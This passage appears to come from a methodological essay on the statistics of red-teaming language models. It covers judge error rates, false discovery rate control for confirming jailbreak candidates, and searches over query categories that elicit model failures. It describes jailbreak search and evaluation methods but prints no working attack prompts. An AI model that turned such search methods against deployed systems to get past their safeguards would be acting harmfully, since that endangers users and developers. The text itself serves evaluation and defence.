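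The correction also assumes that the error rates were measured on the same kind of responses as those being corrected. Timm and colleagues found false-positive rates of 7.6% for chemical requests and zero for cyberattacks, where the judge wrongly flagged none of 92 harmless responses. Using the chemical rates on the 304 flags would give a true rate of about minus 6%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* finds that judge accuracy also varies with the attack, the target model, and the combination of the two. If one attack draws responses that the judge misclassifies, applying the same correction to every attack can leave a weaker attack ranked first. If the judge is hardly better than chance, $t$ and $f$ are nearly equal, and dividing by their difference magnifies small errors.

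The correction fails for candidates that the judge itself selected. In the earlier example, ten of the 30 confirmed candidates are real, and the other 20 produce harmless responses that the judge always wrongly flags. The judge flags every response from all 30, so the observed rate is 100%. If it also catches every real jailbreak and has an average false-positive rate of 2%, the formula gives a true rate of 100%, although two-thirds of the candidates are false. This happens because the 2% is an average over all harmless responses, while the search has picked out the ones that the judge always gets wrong.

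*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, which multiplies the ASR by the share of flagged responses that people judged harmful. This works on selected responses if people labelled a random sample of that selection. The share can't be reused for another search, because it falls as real jailbreaks become rarer. The method also can't account for missed jailbreaks, because nobody labelled the responses that the judge didn't flag.

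### What the remedies cost in missed findings

One remedy is to confirm findings with a different judge from the one that guided the search, as *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends. Another is to use a panel of judges and a voting rule. Both work well if the judges make their mistakes independently. The table shows the effect of both remedies on the same 10,000 responses. Except in the third row, it assumes that every judge has the error rates that Timm and colleagues reported.

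| Method | Real jailbreaks found, out of 100 | False positives | Share of findings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 76 | 228 | 25% |
| A second judge must agree, independent errors | 58 | 5 | 92% |
| A second judge must agree, 57% accurate on flagged responses | 43 | 98 | 31% |
| Two of three judges must agree, independent errors | 86 | 15 | 85% |
| All three judges must agree, independent errors | 45 | 0 | almost 100% |

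The third row is closer to what the evidence suggests. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, four other judges assessed flagged responses, half of them harmful and half harmless. The paper gives two figures for their average accuracy, 53% and 57%. These judges may still do better than chance in general, because the sample excluded the many plain refusals that the first judge had already rejected. But a second judge at the confirmation stage has the same task as these four, since it sees only what the first judge flagged. At 57% accuracy, it would reject 33 of the 76 real jailbreaks and confirm 98 false ones.

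A second judge may also use a narrower definition of harm. If a tester used the HarmBench classifier to confirm findings about Llama 3, most of the misinformation findings would go unconfirmed, which would look like a failure to replicate.

The figures for panels are optimistic for a similar reason. When three of the four judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were wrong about a response, the fourth was usually wrong too. For three of the four judges, accuracy was between 17% and 30% on responses the other three got wrong, compared with 51% to 59% overall. If the judges' errors were independent, accuracy on these responses would have been no lower than usual. On some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still consistently wrong, so agreement on a panel isn't good evidence that a finding is real.

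A strict voting rule can discard many real successes even when it removes false positives. Wan and colleagues' eight judges unanimously flagged only ten of the 1,040 responses. They disagreed about another 112, including 39 of the 48 labelled successes, so requiring a unanimous vote would have missed at least those 39. Accepting a vote from any one judge would have flagged 122 responses, at least 74 of them harmless according to the labels. A majority rule avoids both extremes, but it can't correct an error that most of the judges share.

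Raising a single judge's threshold can make it miss real successes, as a strict vote can. One of the eight judges rated harm from 1 to 5. When Wan and colleagues counted ratings of 3 or more as successes, the ASR was 4.6%, the same as in the human labels. When they counted only ratings of 5, as some researchers do, it fell to 1.3%. That is about 14 responses, so the stricter threshold must have missed at least 34 of the 48 labelled successes.

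Human labelling is the only one of these remedies that doesn't depend on another automatic judge. The labellers should work on a random sample and shouldn't know what the judge decided or which attack produced the response. The cost can be modest. Souly and colleagues spent $2,500 on labels for 1,361 responses, or about $1.84 per response, and took the median of five people's ratings for each. At that price, labelling all 304 flagged responses in the example would cost about $560. If the labels were right, this would remove the 228 false positives and keep the 76 real jailbreaks.

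It would not recover the 24 jailbreaks that the judge missed, which are among the 9,696 unflagged responses. A random sample of 1,000 of these responses, at a cost of about $1,840, would contain two or three of the missed jailbreaks. That is enough to show that the judge misses some jailbreaks, but too few to measure how many. A sample of 300 would have a nearly even chance of containing none, and finding none would still be compatible with up to about 97 missed jailbreaks, more than the judge had found.

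Human labellers make mistakes too. Timm and colleagues had reviewers recheck the 84 responses on which the judge and the first labeller disagreed, without telling them either verdict. The reviewers reversed 18 of the human labels, which raised agreement between the judge and the human labels from 86.0% to 89.0%. Agreement could only go up, because nobody rechecked the responses on which the judge and the labeller agreed, where both could have been wrong. Labelling errors matter most when real jailbreaks are rare. The first labellers found five jailbreaks among the 100 GPT-5.5 responses, and the reviewers rejected all five.

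When the findings are templates or behaviour patterns, the labels are best spread over the confirmed candidates. A judge's repeated mistakes tend to come from particular candidates, and 100 labels drawn from the whole pool of responses might miss one of these. Five blind labels per candidate would usually reveal the mistakes. If at least half of a candidate's flagged responses are harmful, the chance that all five are labelled harmless is at most about 3%. Candidates with a lower share of harmful responses would need more labels, or this check would wrongly discard some of them.

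## Testing a fixed list of candidates on new data

In the worked example, 38 of the 104 prompts that passed the screen rarely work. A tester can separate them from the other 66 by treating each prompt as a hypothesis and testing it on new responses. The calculations below assume that the judge's verdicts are correct.

### Setting up the test

Before running any new tries, the tester fixes and records the exact prompts, the checkpoint, the sampling settings, the judge and the number of tries per prompt. Adding a prompt halfway through, or stopping early because a prompt looks good, changes the error rates in ways these calculations don't account for.

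Each candidate then needs a null hypothesis, the claim that there is nothing to report, and rejecting it counts as a discovery. In this example, the null is that the prompt's true success rate is at most 10%. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, defines behaviour patterns in the same way. One of its example nulls is that a model asked to summarise a famous novel writes more than 100 words at most 20% of the time.

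The tester has to choose the null rate, here 10%, before seeing the new data. It should be higher than both the judge's false-positive rate and the success rate of the plain request. The null rate also determines which attacks the test can find. At 10%, an attack that works one time in ten isn't supposed to pass, so a tester worried about persistent attackers would set a lower rate and run more tries.

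The tester now draws 20 new responses per prompt and counts the successes. The p-value is the probability of getting at least that many successes if the null hypothesis is true. For $x$ successes in $n$ tries it is

$$p=\sum_{i=x}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\,0.1^{i}\,0.9^{\,n-i}$$

| Successes in 20 new tries | p-value | Share of strong prompts (true rate 40%) that do at least this well |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.133 | 98% |
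| 5 | 0.043 | 95% |
| 6 | 0.011 | 87% |
| 7 | 0.0024 | 75% |
| 8 | 0.0004 | 58% |

The formula uses a rate of exactly 10%, the highest the null allows. A prompt with a lower rate reaches these counts less often, so for any true rate under the null, the chance of a p-value of $\alpha$ or less is at most $\alpha$, as the definition of a p-value requires. The p-value is not the probability that the prompt is weak, which also depends on how many of the candidates are weak.

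### Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg

A p-value of 0.043 would be fairly good evidence if we had tested only one prompt. But if we test 104 prompts that all have a true rate of 10%, we would expect four or five of them to reach five successes by luck.

There are two common ways to define the error that a tester wants to limit. Let $R$ be the number of candidates that the test confirms and $V$ the number of those that are false. The family-wise error rate is the probability of confirming even one false candidate, $P(V\ge 1)$. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false ones among those confirmed:

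$$\text{FDR}=E\!\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right]$$

Benjamini and Hochberg introduced the false discovery rate (FDR) in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (1995). They show that it equals the family-wise error rate when every null hypothesis is true, and is otherwise the same or lower. Family-wise control suits cases where a single mistake would ruin the conclusion. They recommend the FDR for screening, where a few false leads are tolerable but too many would waste the next phase of work. A developer with a list of jailbreaks to fix can usually tolerate a few false leads, but an evaluator about to report that a model has one specific dangerous behaviour may not be able to.

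The Bonferroni rule controls the family-wise error rate. It divides the chosen level $\alpha$ by the number of tests $m$ and confirms every candidate with a p-value of at most $\alpha/m$. At a level of 0.10 with 104 tests, the limit is 0.00096, so a prompt needs eight successes out of 20 to be confirmed. About 39 of the 66 strong prompts get that many.

The Benjamini-Hochberg rule controls the FDR at a chosen level $q$:

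1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)}\le p_{(2)}\le\dots\le p_{(m)}$.
2. Find the largest $i$ for which $p_{(i)}\le iq/m$.
3. Confirm the candidates with the $i$ smallest p-values.

Benjamini and Hochberg illustrate the rule with 15 comparisons from a trial of two heart-attack treatments. The fourth-smallest p-value, 0.0095, was for the difference in deaths. At a level of 0.05, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of at most 0.0033, so it rejects only the first three null hypotheses. The Benjamini-Hochberg limit for the fourth is $4\times0.05/15\approx0.013$, so their procedure also rejects the null hypothesis of no difference in deaths.

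For the 104 prompts, with $q=0.10$, the rule accepts candidates with five or more successes and confirms about 63 of the 66 strong prompts. Even if every candidate were false, at most $104\times0.043$, or about 4.5, would reach five successes on average. Since about 63 prompts reach that cut-off, the implied false share is at most 7%. A cut-off of four could let in 13.8 false candidates, and about 65 prompts reach it, so the upper bound on the false share would be 21%, above the 10% limit.

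The cut-off adapts to the data. Five successes are enough only if at least 45 candidates get that many. If just 20 of the 104 prompts were strong, the rule would usually require six successes and confirm about 17.

In this example the actual error rate is far below 10%. A prompt that works 2% of the time has about a 1 in 25,000 chance of succeeding five times in 20, so the list of 63 will almost certainly contain no weak prompts. Even if all 38 weak prompts had a true rate of exactly 10%, only one or two would be included, making up about 2.5% of the list. The FDR is an average over repetitions of the whole procedure, so a particular list can contain a larger share of false findings than $q$.

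The false discovery rate (FDR) is calculated over list entries, so it can mislead when many entries are variations on one theme. If a tester confirms 60 rewordings of one real jailbreak and mistakenly confirms five unrelated false candidates, only 5 of the 65 confirmed entries (8%) are false, but five of the six distinct findings are. Merging near-duplicates before freezing the list avoids this discrepancy.

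### When the tests depend on each other

Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result for independent tests. Tests that use separate responses from a fixed model to a fixed list of prompts meet that condition, even when the prompts are similar, because the randomness in one response doesn't affect the others. The condition fails when tests share data. If a tester compares every candidate with the same 20 responses to a plain request, an unusually low count in that sample makes all the candidates look better.

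The rule still works under one form of positive dependence, positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS). Roughly, PRDS requires that high p-values for the other tests not become less likely as the p-value of a true null rises (Bogomolov and Heller, 2012, *Discovering findings that replicate from a primary study of high dimension*). One-sided tests with any negative correlation between them don't satisfy it, and neither do two-sided tests with any correlation (*Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence*, 2020). Negative correlation would arise if a judge compared prompts in pairs and picked the more harmful response, because one prompt can win only if the other loses.

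The Benjamini-Yekutieli rule is more cautious and works under any dependence between the tests. *False discovery rate control with e-values* (2020) describes it as the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure run at the level $q/\ell_m$, where $\ell_m=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1m$. For 104 tests, $\ell_m$ is about 5.2, so the level falls from 0.10 to 0.019. A prompt then usually needs seven successes, and the tester confirms about 50 strong prompts, compared with 63 under Benjamini-Hochberg and 39 under Bonferroni.

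### The design applied to language models

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, test a fixed list of proposed differences between a modified model and the original. They group prompts by topic and split each group in two. A language model reads about 20 pairs of responses from one half and proposes a single difference between the models. Another language model scores how well each response to prompts from the other half fits that description, and it isn't told which model wrote the response. They compare the two models' scores with a rank test and correct for the number of proposals using the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 0.05.

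One comparison was between Llama 3.1 8B and a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. An average of 108 out of 135 proposed differences passed on prompts about personality and opinions, and about 25 out of 50 passed on prompts designed to elicit stereotypes. So between a fifth and half of the proposed differences were wrong, or at least could not be confirmed, even though the model that proposed them was given real examples.

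Some of the differences that passed were small. Pope and colleagues measure the size of a difference as the chance that a response from one model scores higher than a response from the other, so 50% means no difference. The average on the personality prompts was 74%, but the smallest difference that passed was about 59%. A report of a confirmed behaviour pattern should therefore give the estimated size as well as the p-value.

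### Why the number of tests can fall from 10,000 to 104

The tester began with 10,000 prompts but corrected for only 104 tests. This is valid because the new responses didn't influence which prompts the screen kept. A weak prompt that passed the screen had the same chance of doing well in 20 new tries as it would have had without the screen. The other 9,896 prompts got no second test, so they couldn't produce a false confirmation.

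The argument fails if the tester reuses the screening data. Every kept prompt succeeded at least twice in five tries, so its p-value is at most 0.081 under the null of a 10% success rate. If the tester applied Benjamini-Hochberg to these p-values as though only 104 tests had been run, the threshold for the largest would be $104\times0.10/104=0.10$. All 104 p-values are below it, so the tester would confirm every prompt. More than a third of these findings would be false, despite the nominal FDR of 10%.

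Adding the old tries to the new ones is less harmful but still wrong. For a prompt that passed the screen and has a true success rate of exactly 10%, an ordinary calculation gives a 3.3% chance of at least six successes in 25 tries. The actual chance is about 15%, because passing the screen already guaranteed two successes.

A tester who wants to use the screening data can correct for all 10,000 original tests. With five tries per prompt, both Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg would then almost always accept only prompts that succeeded all five times. On average, one of the 100 strong prompts does that. With about 4% more queries, the second stage raises the number of confirmed prompts from one to 63.

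### Combining the two stages

Geneticists have used two-stage designs for the same reason as red-teamers. Genome-wide association studies test hundreds of thousands of genetic variants for links to a disease. Measuring every variant in every person used to be too expensive, so researchers measured all of them in some people and only the promising ones in the rest.

The usual analysis treated the second stage as a separate replication. In *Joint analysis is more efficient than replication-based analysis* (2006), Skol and colleagues argued for analysing both stages together, correcting for the original number of tests. *Two-stage analyses of sequence variants in association with quantitative traits* gives an example in which the genes that pass the first stage get a final test on all the data, with a Bonferroni correction for the original 3,205 genes. *Methodological Issues in Multistage Genome-Wide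 Association Studies* (2010) explains that a joint analysis has more power because it uses how strongly a variant passed the first stage, while a separate replication uses only the fact that it passed.

Red-teaming may not gain as much. In the worked example, if the tester wants the chance of any false finding to be at most 0.10, a joint analysis would require 11 successes across all 25 tries. It would confirm about 34 strong prompts, fewer than the 39 that Bonferroni confirms on the new tries alone. The separate test confirms more here because most weak prompts succeed far less than 10% of the time, so the screen removes nearly all of them and leaves only 104 tests to correct for.

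If the weak prompts all had a true rate of 10%, about 870 prompts would pass the screen. The separate test would then require nine successes in 20 and confirm only 27 prompts, while the joint analysis would still confirm 34. This case is closer to genetics, where a variant with no link to the disease sits exactly at the null.

A joint analysis also needs a complete record of every first-stage try for every candidate, and a fixed rule for which candidates to keep. An adaptive search that rewrites its prompts after each result doesn't provide these, so a separate test on new tries is safer for most red-teaming.

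### Power and the split of a query budget

The power of a test is the chance that it confirms a candidate whose null hypothesis is false. With 20 tries and a cut-off of five successes, the power is 95% for a prompt with a true success rate of 40%, but 37% for a prompt with a true rate of 20%, which is still twice the rate in the null. With 100 tries and a cut-off of 16, the chance of a false pass is about the same, and the power for the 20% prompt rises to 87%.

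The screen also loses strong prompts, and the budget has to cover both stages. *Methodological Issues in Multistage Genome-Wide Association Studies* describes the usual approach in genetics, which is to choose the thresholds and the split between stages that give the required power and error rate at the lowest total cost. The table shows a similar comparison of plans for the 10,000 prompts. Every plan uses about 52,000 queries, with a null of 10% and Benjamini-Hochberg at 0.10.

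| Screening tries per prompt | Successes needed to be kept | Prompts kept | New tries for each | Strong prompts confirmed, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 456 | 70 | 64 |
| 3 | 1 | 661 | 33 | 75 |
| 4 | 1 | 856 | 14 | 45 |
| 5 | 2 | 104 | 20 | 63 |

The best of these plans uses a little under 60% of the queries for screening. With two tries per prompt, the second stage confirms nearly every strong prompt it receives, but the screen has already rejected 36 strong prompts. With four tries and the same loose rule, the screen rejects only 13, but it passes too many weak prompts and leaves too few queries to test them properly. When Madras and colleagues add a confirmation stage to existing search methods, they use half the queries for the search and half for new tests, which is a reasonable default when the tester knows little about the candidates.

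The ranking depends on costs as well as on the assumed success rates and the share of strong prompts, which a tester can only guess before starting. *Marker selection for whole-genome association studies with two-stage designs* lists the relative price of a measurement in each stage among the factors that determine the best design. In red-teaming, confirmation may cost far more per response if people label the results. At the $1.84 per response that Souly and colleagues paid, labelling every confirmation response would cost about $3,800 with the plan in the last row and about $40,000 with the plan that uses three screening tries, which finds 12 more strong prompts.

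### What a non-significant result means

About three of the 66 strong prompts will get fewer than five successes in their new tries and fail the test. The tester can't tell from the results alone that these prompts are strong. For example, a prompt with four successes in 20 tries has a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 44%, so its true success rate could be well below the null or as high as those of the prompts that passed.

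Failing on every try doesn't show that a prompt is safe. If its true success rate is $r$, the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for $r$ gives an upper limit of roughly $3/n$ at 95% confidence. For 20 failures that is 15%, or 14% by the exact formula. About 25 of the 38 weak prompts will have no successes in their 20 new tries, and the data for each will still be compatible with a rate above 10%.

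Showing that a prompt does not work requires a separate test with the null hypothesis reversed, which assumes that the prompt succeeds at least 10% of the time until the data rule this out. At 95% confidence, this takes 29 straight failures for a single prompt, or 73 from each prompt to make the claim for all 104 at once with a Bonferroni correction. Showing that a prompt does not work therefore usually takes several times as many queries as finding that its success could not be confirmed.

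### Estimating how many candidates are false

A tester can also estimate the share of false candidates on a list without deciding which ones they are. John Storey's method from 2002 starts from the fact that p-values from true nulls, if exact, are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while p-values from real effects are mostly near 0. Most p-values above some middle value $\lambda$, such as 0.5, should therefore belong to true nulls. If $m$ is the number of candidates, the estimated share of true nulls is

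$$\hat\pi_0=\frac{\text{number of p-values above }\lambda}{(1-\lambda)\,m}$$

If 30 out of 100 candidates have p-values above 0.5, about as many true nulls should lie below it, so the estimate is 60%.

Madras and colleagues used this estimate to check lists of behaviour patterns that language models had declared without any statistical test. They sent 100 new queries for each declared pattern and computed a p-value. Counting every pattern with a p-value above 0.05 as false would have misclassified real patterns too weak to show up in 100 queries. The estimated false discovery rates were between about 0.4 and 1 for all the methods, including one modelled on adaptive red-teaming. The tasks were mostly harmless, such as finding out when an image model favours cats of one colour, so the rates may differ for jailbreaks. They are still a good reason not to trust a search agent's own judgement about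 which patterns are real.

The estimate can be badly off when the null hypothesis covers a range of success rates. In the worked example, about 38 of the 104 prompts would have p-values above 0.5, nearly all of them weak prompts. Dividing 38 by $0.5\times104$ gives an estimate that 73% of the candidates, or 76, are false, which is twice the real number. The estimate is too high because the weak prompts succeed far less than 10% of the time, so their p-values cluster near 1 instead of spreading out evenly.

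An overestimate is at least cautious. Some versions of Benjamini-Hochberg divide the level $q$ by $\hat\pi_0$ to gain power, which here would raise the level from 0.10 to 0.14 but leave the cut-off at five successes. Dependence between tests complicates this further, and *Inequalities for the false discovery rate (FDR) under dependence* (2014) adapts the estimate to p-values that are dependent within blocks.

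### Claims that an effect holds in two settings

So far both stages have used the same checkpoint and the same judge, so each prompt has one true success rate and the new tries are enough to test it. A broader claim might be that a jailbreak works both in a chat window and when the same model runs as an agent with tools. Each prompt then has two true success rates, and one may be high while the other is near zero.

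Bogomolov and Heller developed replicability analysis to test such claims. Their null hypothesis is that the effect is missing from at least one of the two studies, so rejecting it requires evidence from both. Pooling the results doesn't test this hypothesis, because a strong effect in one study can make the combined p-value tiny on its own. Testing only the second study isn't enough either. In *Deciding whether follow-up studies have replicated findings*, Heller, Bogomolov and Benjamini (2013) call the results of that approach discoveries of the follow-up study rather than replicated findings.

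Keeping the candidates that pass a valid test in each study can also go wrong. Suppose 500 of 1,000 jailbreaks work only in chat, the other 500 work only in the agent, and the tests detect every one that works. Benjamini-Hochberg at 0.05 on the chat data would confirm the 500 that work there and, by chance, about 13 of the others. Those 13 do work in the agent, so they would also pass the second test. The final list would have 13 or 14 entries, all of them false because no jailbreak works in both settings.

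Bogomolov and Heller avoid this by making a candidate meet two limits at once, both tied to the number of candidates that meet them. Of $m$ candidates in the first study, let $R_1$ go on to the second. The tester divides the overall level $q$ into $q_1$ for the first study and $q-q_1$ for the second, then finds the largest $r$ for which exactly $r$ candidates satisfy

$$p_1\le\frac{r\,q_1}{m}\quad\text{and}\quad p_2\le\frac{r\,(q-q_1)}{R_1}$$

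Those $r$ candidates count as replicated. The second limit involves only the candidates that went on to the second study, for the same reason as before. The guarantee requires the studies to be independent and, in the basic version, the tests within the first study to be independent of each other. It also requires a simple rule for choosing what to follow up, such as a fixed p-value cut-off or Benjamini-Hochberg. Versions of Benjamini-Hochberg that first estimate the share of true nulls don't qualify.

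A quick screen is too weak to serve as the first study. With 10,000 prompts and $q_1=0.05$, a single replicated finding would need a p-value of 0.000005 or less in the first study. With five tries, the smallest possible p-value is 0.00001, when all five succeed.

The 20 new tries on the 104 prompts work much better. Suppose they were in chat. Benjamini-Hochberg at 0.05 would require six successes and select about 58 prompts, and the tester would run each one 20 times in the agent. If 40 of the 58 still work 40% of the time there and the other 18 almost never work, about 35 will have at least six successes in both settings. The tester can claim those 35 work in both, with an FDR of at most 10%.

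Heller and colleagues summarise the evidence for each finding as an r-value, the lowest false discovery rate at which it would count as replicated. A study of a kidney disease tested 444,882 genetic variants and followed up 61. Seven had r-values of 0.05 or less, and the other 54 had values of 1. In a study of Crohn's disease, 52 of the 126 variants followed up counted as replicated. The variant with the 35th-smallest combined p-value was not among them, because its r-value was 0.09. Ranking by combined evidence would have placed it above variants with better support from both studies.

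## From one successful prompt to new prompts

New responses to the same prompt can show that it works on a given checkpoint, but they don't show a developer what to fix. The cause could be the request, the persona, the language or one odd phrase, and a single prompt combines all of them. To separate these possible causes, the tester has to predict which other prompts should also work, then write some and try them.

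### Describing a class and sampling from it

*Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, gives a mild example. Asked in Chinese for a short, casual essay about the Spring Festival, Claude Sonnet 4 often wrote about its own childhood in China. That broke a principle that the assistant shouldn't imply it has a life history, although some readers would call it ordinary first-person writing.

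One such essay becomes a testable claim about a class in four steps:

1. Describe the class in words. Here the description has five parts: the query is in Chinese, asks for an essay about the Spring Festival, gives a length, wants a colloquial style and is concise.
2. Fix a way of generating prompts from the description, usually a language model with set instructions and sampling settings.
3. Generate new prompts from the description alone. A generator that sees the earlier successes will tend to copy them.
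4. Remove any prompts that don't fit the description, then send the rest to the target.

The last check matters because generators can stray from the description they are given. One of Rahn and colleagues' descriptions concerns advertisements that reflect the social attitudes of the early 20th century, but two of the three queries they print for it are about the 1950s. The tester should discard such prompts before the target answers, because a tester who discards them afterwards may unintentionally drop inconvenient results.

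The claim also needs to include a behaviour and a rate, as the hypotheses of Madras and colleagues do. An example is "Claude Sonnet 4 claims a life history in more than 10% of its responses to this class". If the tester tries several descriptions, the multiple-testing correction must include each one.

### Searching over descriptions

Rahn and colleagues search over the descriptions themselves, which they call categories, instead of starting from a successful prompt. They want to find failures that ordinary users will run into. Fixed test sets contain too few queries to catch rare failures, and optimised prompts are often so peculiar that no user would type them. Even a rare category can matter. If one query in a million belongs to it and 29% of the responses are bad, a service with ten million queries a day will produce about three bad responses daily.

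To build the search, the team collected 1.4 million public user queries, about 85% of them from two large sets of chatbot conversations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed ten attributes of each query, such as its topic, tone or format. The team then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to write realistic category descriptions (the category generator) and queries that fit a given description (the query generator).

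To score a category $c$, the query generator writes 16 new queries $x_i$, and the target gives one response $y_i$ to each. A reward model, which acts as the judge, rates how badly each response violates a given principle, and the category's score is the mean:

$$R(c)=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16} r(x_i,y_i)$$

The ratings have no natural unit, so scores are comparable only within one principle. The 12 principles, adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, cover racism, sexism, illegal activity, threats to humanity and claims to have a body, among other things.

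The team tried two search methods. Category-Level RL trains the category generator with reinforcement learning to write higher-scoring descriptions. The query generator stays fixed, so the search can't optimise individual queries. Query-Category Iteration keeps the five highest-scoring queries and has Claude 3.7 Sonnet summarise their common features as five attributes. The method then generates new queries from subsets of those attributes and from random categories, updates the top five and repeats. The baseline drew categories at random, which Rahn and colleagues compare to simulating a deployment.

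Each method had 102,400 queries to the target per run, and the scores are averages of three runs. On Llama 3.1 8B, the team compared the methods on all 12 principles. Depending on the principle, the best category scored between −2.25 and 3.15 with random sampling, between 2.10 and 11.7 with Category-Level RL, and between 0.89 and 10.9 with Query-Category Iteration. Category-Level RL scored highest on 11 of the 12 principles, though Query-Category Iteration reached high scores with fewer queries. The team also compared the methods on four principles with Llama, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 30B and GPT-4.1 Mini. Category-Level RL and Query-Category Iteration both beat random sampling in all 16 combinations of principle and model.

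The comparison of methods covers four of the study's seven target models. The other three (Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1) appear only in examples and follow-up measurements. The comparison also allowed queries that openly asked for bad behaviour. To find more surprising failures, the team ran searches with a filter that gave such queries the minimum score, and reported the results as examples. The comparison therefore shows that the search works, but it doesn't measure how often innocent queries lead to bad behaviour.

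The winning scores are probably somewhat too high, because the team chose each winner on only 16 queries and doesn't describe scoring it again. But luck can't explain the whole advantage of reinforcement learning over random sampling. In one comparison on GPT-4.1 Mini, the best category from reinforcement learning scored 9.1, while the best from random sampling scored −1.5. Individual scores in the randomly sampled category ran from −4.5 to 2.9. If those are the 16 scoring queries, the mean has a standard error of about 0.5, and picking the best of 6,400 such categories, the number the budget allows, would add about two points by luck.

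The reward model is a greater concern because it both guided the search and supplied the final scores. The team trained it on synthetic responses and on preferences from GPT-4.1 Mini.

For failures that are easy to define, Rahn and colleagues use a measure much closer to a confirmation test. This measure, the category success rate, is the share of responses that show one specified behaviour. Each response is to a newly generated query, and GPT-4.1 Mini answers a yes-or-no question about it. In one category, queries in Russian asked for a certain number of drawbacks of Paris, based on tourists' complaints. Claude 3.5 Haiku described migrants as a problem in 29.2% of its responses.

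### Classes that are too narrow or too wide

A category can be so narrow that every new prompt is nearly the original. The category that scored 9.1 on GPT-4.1 Mini had more than ten attributes, one of which specified the query's exact closing phrase. Even its lowest-scoring query got 8.4. The category that Query-Category Iteration found for the same principle was looser, with a mean of 3.4 and scores from −3.7 to 8.7. Rahn and colleagues also saw queries become more alike as reinforcement learning added attributes. Sending 100 queries from such a narrow category is close to sending one query 100 times, so a high success rate is weak evidence of what happens without the closing phrase.

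Testing too wide a class of prompts hides the effect. Suppose a model fails on 40% of casual requests for festival essays in Chinese and on 1% of other essay requests, and that the casual festival requests make up one in 20 essay requests. The failure rate over all essay requests is then about 3%. A test with a null rate of 10% would reject the wide claim, and a tester who stopped there would miss a serious fault.

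Researchers can find the boundary by changing one attribute at a time and generating new prompts for each altered description. Rahn and colleagues did this with the Paris category, replacing each of its four attributes with five alternatives, such as Ukrainian or Polish for the language and Rome or London for the city. All 20 changes lowered the success rate, so the 29.2% rate doesn't apply to queries about the drawbacks of cities in general. The appendix doesn't give the number of queries behind each rate, which makes it hard to say how much any single attribute matters.

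They also broadened the Spring Festival category by repeatedly removing the attribute that mattered least. They removed conciseness first, then the length, the Chinese language and the colloquial style, which left only the topic. The rate of invented life histories fell as the category became broader. For a confirmation test, a tester can write a few nested descriptions like these in advance, test each on its own new prompts, and report the broadest one that passes.

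### How many prompts and how many responses

Suppose the tester generates $m$ prompts from a class and draws $n$ responses to each. Every prompt has its own success rate $p$, and across the class these rates have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma_b$. The estimated success rate for the class is the share of successes among all $mn$ responses, and its variance is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{m}+\frac{E[p(1-p)]}{mn}$$

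The first term comes from random variation in which prompts the generator wrote, and the second from random variation in the responses. Sampling more responses per prompt reduces only the second term. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the same split for benchmark questions.

If a class has a mean success rate of 0.3 and a between-prompt standard deviation of 0.3, the average within-prompt variance $E[p(1-p)]$ is $\mu(1-\mu)-\sigma_b^2 = 0.21-0.09 = 0.12$. The table shows three ways to allocate 1,000 responses.

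| Prompts | Responses to each | Variance from the prompts | Variance from the responses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.00900 | 0.00012 | 0.096 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.00090 | 0.00012 | 0.032 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.00009 | 0.00012 | 0.014 |

The 95% margin of error is about 19 percentage points with 10 prompts and about 6 with 100. Even unlimited responses to the 10 prompts would only reduce the standard error from 9.6 to 9.5 percentage points.

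A tester who treats the 1,000 responses as independent will get a standard error of 0.014 in every row, which for 10 prompts is less than a sixth of the correct value. To correct this, the tester can average the responses to each prompt, then divide the standard deviation of those $m$ averages by $\sqrt{m}$. The resulting standard error accounts for chance in both the choice of prompts and the sampling of responses.

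Extra responses help at first. In Miller's example, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Compared with one response per question, two cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two-thirds.

For a fixed number of responses, sampling one per prompt gives the most precise average, but it can't show whether every prompt works some of the time or a few work every time. Telling these apart takes at least two responses per prompt. More responses per prompt are worthwhile when people have to check each new prompt by hand, because adding a prompt then takes more work than sampling another response.

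Lowering the temperature is not a good way to reduce noise. In the same example, Miller uses true-or-false questions to show why. At temperature 0, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, and the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. That equals the total variance of single answers at the original temperature, but sampling more answers to each question no longer reduces it.

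### Near-duplicates and clustered standard errors

These formulas assume that the generator draws each prompt independently. In practice, many prompts share a request or a template, or are rewordings of each other, and they tend to succeed or fail together. In an extreme case, 78% of the questions from one search by Perez and colleagues contained the same word.

Suppose the 100 prompts in the table are ten requests with ten rewordings each. If all rewordings of a request have the same success rate, the standard error rises from 0.032 to 0.096, the same as if there were only ten prompts. If half of the between-prompt variance comes from the request and half from the wording, the standard error is 0.071.

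Clustered standard errors correct for this without requiring the tester to know how similar the prompts are. The tester puts related prompts in the same cluster. For $N$ prompts with average scores $s_i$ and overall mean $\bar s$, Miller's formula is equivalent to

$$\text{SE}=\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(s_i-\bar s)\Big)^2}$$

The formula adds up the deviations within each cluster, then squares the sum. If the prompts in a cluster succeed together, their deviations accumulate and the standard error grows, whereas the deviations of unrelated prompts partly cancel out.

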